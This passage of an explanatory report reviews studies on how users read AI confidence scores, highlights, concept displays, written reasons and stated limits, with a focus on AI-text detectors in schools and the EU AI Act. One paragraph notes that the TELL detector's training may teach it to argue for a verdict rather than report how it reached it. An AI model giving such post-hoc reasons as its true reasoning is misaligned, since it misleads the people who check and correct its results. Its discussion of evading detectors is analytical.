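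People can learn to correct a misleading scale if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged, over 50 rounds, whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour of dots. The dots gave no clue, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. After each round, they found out whether they had judged correctly. In the last ten rounds, they were right 87% of the time with an overconfident AI, 88% with an underconfident one and 86% with an ordinary scale.

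Participants had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of people in that group did not learn the pattern. Teachers would find it even harder to correct for a misleading scale, because they seldom learn whether a flag was right.

### What users think a score means

A correct score can still mislead users who misunderstand what it measures. Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University, scores Twitter accounts on how likely they are to be bots (accounts controlled by software). *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) explains that the original score was the share of decision trees in the model that classified the account as a bot. Many early users thought a score of 0.3 meant that the account had a 30% chance of being a bot, or that it was 30% automated.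 An explanation on the website did not end the confusion.

In May 2018, the developers calibrated the score, moved it to a scale from 0 to 5 so that it looked less like a probability, and added a separate figure for the probability that the account is fully automated.

The separate figure was necessary because about half of the accounts in the training data were bots, while the developers estimated that only 15% of Twitter accounts were. At that rate, a calibrated score that means a 50% chance of being a bot in a sample that is half bots means only a 15% chance on Twitter. A score that means 90% in the same sample means about 61% on Twitter.

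In a survey after the change, more than 80% of 731 visitors to the site said the scores were easy to understand. But these were mostly active users who chose to answer, and a score can seem easy to someone who misreads it, for example by taking 0.3 to mean "30% automated".

Users of medical software can also confuse how much of something is present with the system's confidence that it is there. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) describes LungX, a program for lung scans that shows how widespread a disease is but not the model's confidence in its finding. A doctor who mistook a high severity score for high confidence could fail to notice that a diagnosis is doubtful. Teachers make a similar mistake when they read Turnitin's "96% AI" as a 96% chance that AI wrote the text.

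It also matters whether a number answers the user's question. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had 60 people keep a drone steady while a detector looked for threats in photos. Participants could switch screens to check the photos, but this took time away from steering. Each group learned a different fact about the detector:

| What participants learned | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
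|---|---|---|
| How often it was right overall | 74% | 90% |
| How often its alarms and its silences were right | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% |
| How often it caught threats and cleared safe photos | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% |

When the less reliable detector gave no alarm, people who knew how often it was right in such cases left the photos unchecked 84% of the time. The figure was 47% for those who knew its overall accuracy and 38% for those who knew how often it caught threats and cleared safe photos. The last group also had the lowest total scores. To work out how often the detector was right when it gave no alarm, they would have had to combine their two figures with the base rate, which they had not been given. The type of number made no significant difference to trust or to how people responded to alarms.

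### Turning scores back into categories

Users who see a score often turn it into a category. The students with two warning levels mostly acted on the upper levels and ignored the lowest, and many of the pilots treated low confidence as a reason to reject the advice. Before Botometer's developers added the probability, some Twitter accounts that used the tool to expose bots had to pick a somewhat arbitrary threshold.

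Turning scores back into categories is partly unavoidable, because a person deciding whether to act needs a threshold somewhere. Users who see the score can choose a threshold that suits the decision, whereas users who see only a category have to accept the one chosen by the vendor or the organisation. But users can choose badly, and two teachers at the same school may choose differently. And if the score is a share of sentences, as Turnitin's is, no threshold corresponds to a particular chance of misconduct.

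### A score without reasons

Users who see a low score may know to be careful but not know what to check. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had 130 people check a program's labels for photos of cats and dogs, a task like the one Meyers and colleagues used. A green border meant at least 80% confidence and a yellow border meant less. Each round had 15 photos and lasted 18 seconds. The program made five errors per round, all on photos with yellow borders.

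Participants soon noticed that the photos with yellow borders were the ones to check, but many also checked those with green borders. One noticed that the program was wrong only when it lacked confidence, but still distrusted it and checked every photo, so the borders saved that participant no work.

For half of the participants, the errors were all on photos of cats and dogs. The borders didn't show why the program's confidence was low, so people guessed that the cause was the lighting, the angle or the breed. For the other half, the errors were on photos of squirrels and other small animals. The researchers had told everyone that the program could classify only cats and dogs, so a yellow border around a squirrel made sense. People in the second group felt they understood better how the program worked, and they corrected errors faster. But they corrected slightly fewer, 4.25 out of five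 per round compared with 4.57, possibly because they checked the photos less carefully.

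## Showing reasons, stating limits and training users

Developers can give users more than a score, and each addition could correct a different false belief:

| What users get | What it shows | A false belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words or image regions | Which parts of this case affected the score most | "It flagged the essay because of the dashes" |
| Intermediate concepts | Which familiar properties the system found on the way to its result | "It checked the sender's address" |
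| Written reasons | An argument for the result in ordinary language | "There is nothing in the essay I can check" |
| Statements of known limits | Kinds of case in which the system often fails | "It works as well on 200 words as on 2,000" |
| Instruction | What the system takes in and how it reaches a result | "It searches a store of chatbot answers" |

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, distinguishes two ways to stop people from accepting wrong results. One is to get them to weigh the evidence themselves, for instance by asking for their own answer first. The other is to help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Highlighting a sentence could do either, since a teacher can judge the sentence or learn from it what the detector responds to. But a teacher who can't recognise AI writing may gain little from rereading the sentence.

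### Highlighted words and regions

A highlight is often calculated separately, after the system has produced its result. One method for images starts from a neural network's output and works back through its layers, giving each pixel a share of the score. The program then draws a heat map in which red regions supported the category and blue regions counted against it.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested saliency maps, a type of heat map, with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For every photo, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. People predicted 60.7% of the results correctly with the maps and 55.1% without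 them, a difference of less than one photo in 14. Participants predicted fewer than half of the network's errors, and seeing the network's scores made no significant difference to their predictions.

The maps had a larger effect on what people thought the network responded to. Among people who saw maps, 84% of the features they named were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% among people who saw no maps. Contrast and lighting can also affect a network, but a map can't highlight them because they belong to the whole photo. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from such properties.

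Highlighting text also doesn't explain why the detector flagged it. A teacher who sees one sentence in red still has to guess whether the detector reacted to its vocabulary, its length or its resemblance to the sentences around it. If the detector responds to sentences being similar in length, the cause isn't in any single sentence. The coloured words in the emotion meter worked better because the meter's model mostly just added up word weights.

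Users can also mistake an early step for the result. Some phone apps that recognise objects scatter dots over the camera image while they work. Kittley-Davies, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Feedback from Different Computer Vision Processing Stages*, built an app for stop-motion films that aligned each frame with the one before by matching distinctive points in the background. It needed a detailed background to work. Forty people without technical training used it, ten in each group, and twice explained their choice of background:

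| What the screen added | Explanations that showed correct understanding |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 20 |
| Dots on every distinctive point in the picture | 8 of 20 |
| Dots only on points that matched the previous frame | 14 of 20 |
| A live preview of the aligned picture | 16 of 20 |

Some people who saw dots on every distinctive point thought the dots marked the moving character. Two of them chose the plainest background, the worst option, to help the app find the character. One was puzzled when dots then appeared on a cloud, but still believed this. With ten people per group, the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be chance, but the dots clearly did not help as much as feedback from the later steps. Developers who highlight whatever is easiest to extract from a model may give users something else to misinterpret.

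### Intermediate concepts

A concept bottleneck model divides the decision into two steps. A network g detects which of a few familiar concepts are present in the input x, giving a list c = g(x). A simple formula f then turns the list into a category, y = f(c). The formula uses only the list, so users can see which concepts led to the category, but not why the network detected them.

Suppose a model adds 2 points to an email's score for "time pressure", adds 2 for "problem alert" and subtracts 3 for "operational tone". It labels the email fraudulent if the total is above 2. An IT department emails staff that their passwords will expire on Friday. The model detects the first two concepts but misses the operational tone, so the total is 4 and the label is "fraudulent". A user who notices the omission can switch that concept on, which lowers the total to 1 and changes the label to "legitimate".

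*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this kind of display. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photo showed. Everyone judged ten items without learning the right answers. The models were right on eight of the ten and showed six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

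| What participants saw | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Category only | 81% | 79% |
| Category and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Category and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The three groups with AI did not differ significantly in either experiment. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the category. This 13-point gain adds less than 3 points to the overall average because only two emails in ten had a wrong label. The figures imply that both groups scored about 87% on the emails the model got right. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject wrong labels without making them doubt correct ones. However, the 13-point gain was only just statistically significant, and there was no such difference in the bird experiment.

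People who could change the concepts mostly changed ones the model had got wrong. With the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. When they made at least one change, they identified 88% of birds correctly, compared with 79% when they made none. With the emails, changing concepts did not improve accuracy. One likely reason is that anyone can see whether a bird has a striped chest, while people can disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure.

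About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on the birds to 86%, significantly higher than with the category alone. However, excluding people after the experiment undoes the random assignment, and those who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain everything, since the same exclusion made no difference in the email experiment.

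An AI-text detector could also show concepts, such as "even sentence lengths" or "few rare words". A teacher could check whether the text has these properties but would not know how much they matter. Most people have some idea why a fraudster would create time pressure, but few know how often students write sentences of even length. Listing the properties would also add no evidence to the flag, because the detector has already used them to compute its score.

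### Written reasons

Unlike highlights, written reasons can refer to facts outside the case and explain why a detail matters. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested both kinds of explanation on 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Each person judged eight news items, first alone and then with a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI, which was right about six of them. Some saw only the rating, some also saw highlights and a readability grade, and some saw the rating with a short written explanation.

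Averaged over all three versions, the AI's help raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82%. The journalists' accuracy did not change significantly, going from 88% to 89%. Crowdworkers with written explanations came close to the journalists, while those with highlights remained significantly behind. But each version had at most ten journalists, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the crowdworkers had caught up. People also wrote the explanations, as an ideal version of what a future system might produce, and an automatic system could write worse ones.

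*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller benefit when people judged whether tutors had responded correctly to students. Written reasoning with highlighting improved accuracy modestly, but highlighting alone had no significant effect. In most conditions, people with the AI's help were still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. They also took longer with its help, so a teacher with many essays might skip the reasons.

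*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) presents TELL, a detector that marks passages in a text, labels each as a sign of human or AI writing, and gives a reason for each label. In one example, a passage describes a file-sharing system that uses two servers, "with one acting as both the server and the other as the client". TELL's explanation points out the contradiction. A reader can confirm it without knowing anything about detectors, and can also consider whether a confused student might have written the passage.

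On 5,000 texts, half of them AI-written, TELL caught 63.8% of the AI texts at a threshold that flagged 1% of the human ones. Creo and Ranganath also compared its reasons with comments by human experts on 200 documents. Five language models judged both on criteria such as concreteness and plausibility, and preferred TELL's reasons 72.3% of the time. No teachers or other users took part, so the comparison does not show whether the reasons help users make better decisions. TELL's reasons were also about a quarter longer on average, and language models may favour prose like their own.

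When Creo and Ranganath looked at cases that TELL got wrong, they often could not find any specific sign of who had written the text. This limits every detector that gives reasons, because if a text contains nothing a person could recognise as a sign of AI, any readable reason for flagging it has to be wrong, trivial or incomplete.

### How reasons can mislead

An explanation can describe a text accurately but still be wrong about why the detector flagged it. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) tested whether three public detectors respond to formatting. Changing the line breaks in machine-written scientific abstracts reversed 42% to 58% of one detector's correct decisions, after adjusting for the effect of a placebo change. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector depended less on formatting, and a third detector, RADAR, did not depend on it in these abstracts. Suppose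 the most affected detector flagged an abstract, and an explanation added to the result gave generic phrasing as the reason. The phrasing might well be generic, but the flag could depend on the line breaks. A teacher who accepted the explanation would not know to distrust the detector on text copied from a PDF, where the lines often break differently.

Creo and Ranganath similarly criticize detectors that compute a score first and explain it afterwards. TELL produces its annotations and verdict together, but this doesn't guarantee that the annotations led to the verdict. During training, another language model rated how credible the annotations were, and TELL received a higher reward for credible ones. In some training rounds, it also received the correct label before it wrote its reasons. Both methods can teach a system to write a good argument for a conclusion rather than report how it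 reached that conclusion.

Good arguments can also make wrong results more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that written reasons raise the share of correct flags that teachers accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong flags they accept from 50% to 70%. If a is the share of flags that are correct, teachers' accuracy on flagged essays changes by

10a − 20(1 − a) percentage points.

Showing reasons would help if more than two-thirds of the flags were correct. If 90% were correct, it would raise accuracy by 7 points. In the supervised classes, where only about 8% were correct, it would lower accuracy by almost 18 points. So an experiment with a mostly accurate system may find that reasons help, even though the same reasons would lower accuracy where most flags are wrong.

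In the experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, crowdworkers followed the two wrong ratings more than journalists did. Explanations increased crowdworkers' trust in the system. The researchers warn that explanations can lead lay people to trust a system blindly, but comparing crowdworkers with journalists cannot separate the effect of explanations from that of experience.

Even an accurate reason can mislead a user who takes it for the whole rule. If a detector highlights three stock phrases, a student may conclude that essays without them won't be flagged. But the phrases may have mattered only because the rest of the essay had already brought the score close to the threshold. The office worker made the reverse mistake when one conversation didn't change the manager's display and the worker concluded that the system didn't use sound.

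### When users can see the whole model

Showing the complete rule would avoid both a mismatch and an omission. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the model's estimate. The model used either two features or eight, but its estimates were practically the same, so only the presentation differed.

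The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model's numbers were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow it significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, since the model was more accurate than they were.

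The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms contributed $1.05 million to its estimate, which was much too high. People who saw these numbers had the information they needed to find the mistake, yet they stayed closer to the model's estimate than people who did not see them. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

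Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its numbers corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, which almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the numbers.

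People in the apartment study correctly understood how the system worked and still missed its error, because they also had to notice that the case was unusual. For a teacher, a note such as "this essay is much shorter than those the detector was tested on" may be more useful than a full list of weights. The study used a pricing task and a very simple model, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a detector.

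### Stating limits

A statement of limits avoids some of these problems because it does not have to explain the model. It can still fail if users cannot connect it to the case in front of them.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 418 people in the UK. Participants looked at 15 results from a program that assesses photos of skin for melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Each result came with a melanoma score, a separate reliability score and a heat map. Beforehand, participants received one of five introductions: no examples, two confident results, two uncertain results, one of each, or one of each plus a warning about the program's limits. The warning showed that slightly turning, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the result.

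A check suggested that participants had taken in the warning, but it had little effect on their judgements. People who read it gave somewhat different ratings of trust and accuracy for individual results than people who saw no examples, but these differences were inconsistent across the analyses. After the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to trust AI and other background factors, the warning made no significant difference to overall trust in the program. Confident and uncertain examples had similar effects.

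The set of 15 results that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the program's actual performance. The introductions explained another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information. But the program's accuracy differed between the sets, which accounts for part of the 31%, because the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating. The sets explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions explained about 5%.

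Participants' ratings did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, perhaps because nobody told them which results were right. They also rated trust, trustworthiness and accuracy almost identically, so they may not have distinguished between the three. They never had to make a decision, such as whether to see a doctor, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have changed their behavior.

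The warning that small changes to a photo could alter the result was also hard to use, because it did not identify which of the 15 photos had this problem. Turnitin's published limits are easier to apply, since a teacher can see whether a text is repetitive or only a few hundred words long. Limits will probably help most if they describe something the user can recognise and appear next to the results they affect.

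### Teaching people how the system works

A short lesson can improve users' mental models in ways that ordinary use often does not. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people an internet radio service that chose songs for them and adjusted to their feedback. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on how to use the service. Half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it measured similarity between artists and where it found the words that described them.

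The researchers then asked six multiple-choice questions about how to get certain results from the service. They weighted each answer by how sure the participant was:

score = Σ (correctness × confidence).

Correctness was 1 or −1, and confidence ran from 1 to 4, so scores could range from −24 to 24. Confident wrong answers scored lower than wrong guesses. People with the extra lesson scored significantly higher immediately afterwards and again five days later.

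Five days of use did not significantly change either group's score, but it made people without the extra lesson more confident that they understood the service. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the trained group's level.

Training did not make people significantly more satisfied with the songs. Participants whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to think that adjusting the service had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only about 7% of the variation in that opinion. Better understanding could have made their adjustments more successful, or successful adjustments could have taught them more. The service had no objectively right answers, so the study could not show whether training helps people catch errors.

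In the first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an automated aid. Navigation rules favour turning right, but the aid sometimes advised turning left because that was safer overall. The instructions told students that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the navigation rules. Students followed its correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, which Pharmer and colleagues compare with 48% in an earlier study whose instructions did not mention the rules. Students also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85% in the earlier study.

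This suggests that the explanation corrected the false belief that advice to turn left meant the aid didn't account for the rules. But the earlier aid in fact didn't account for them, so the two studies differed in how the aid worked as well as in what students knew about it. Elsewhere, the paper gives 63% as the earlier rate for left turns, which would mean no improvement. No group used the new aid without hearing the explanation, so the cause remains uncertain.

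The second experiment had a proper comparison group but tested confidence figures instead of instruction. Half of the 56 students saw how confident the aid was in each piece of advice. Those who did followed its advice to turn 75% of the time, and the others 72%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 61% and 51%. Neither difference was significant. The display may have been too subtle, because the confidence figures ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's accuracy ranged from 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest.

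Trust also predicted behaviour poorly. In the first experiment, the correlation between students' trust in the aid and how often they followed it was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Training that changes how much teachers trust a detector may therefore have little effect on what they do with a flag.

### Reasons and evasion

Developers may not want to publish reasons because people could use them to avoid detection. The line-break finding shows that this concern is realistic, since a student who knew about that weakness could often get an AI-written text past the detector without changing a word. But a teacher who did not know about it would trust a "no flag" result too much.

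The risk that disclosure will help students evade detection depends on what the developer discloses and to whom. Highlights show a student which sentences to rewrite, and a student who can run the detector repeatedly can test each change. Some limits are harder to exploit. Turnitin discloses that it does not reliably detect AI text in bullet points, but a teacher will easily notice a student who hands in bullet points instead of an essay.

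Secrecy doesn't prevent evasion either, since programs that disguise AI writing can work against detectors that give no reasons. Creo and Ranganath describe honest students who add typing errors, simplify their style or use such programs because they fear a false accusation. These students don't know what the detectors look for, and better information might persuade some of them to stop.

A school could let teachers see the reasons while limiting how often students can run the detector. But a student accused of misconduct needs to see the evidence to answer it, so the school would have to show that student the reasons too. A developer could give detailed reasons to independent testers and publish only what the testers learn about the detector's limits. This would keep the exact rule secret but would not explain the result for a particular essay.

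### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13). The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and known circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe technical features that help explain the output.

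Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse a result. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Neither article prescribes a score, a highlight or a written reason for every result. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the Act leaves open what counts as a meaningful explanation.

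High-risk uses include monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. It is less clear whether a teacher's use of a detector on a take-home essay also counts as high-risk.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including those in education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.
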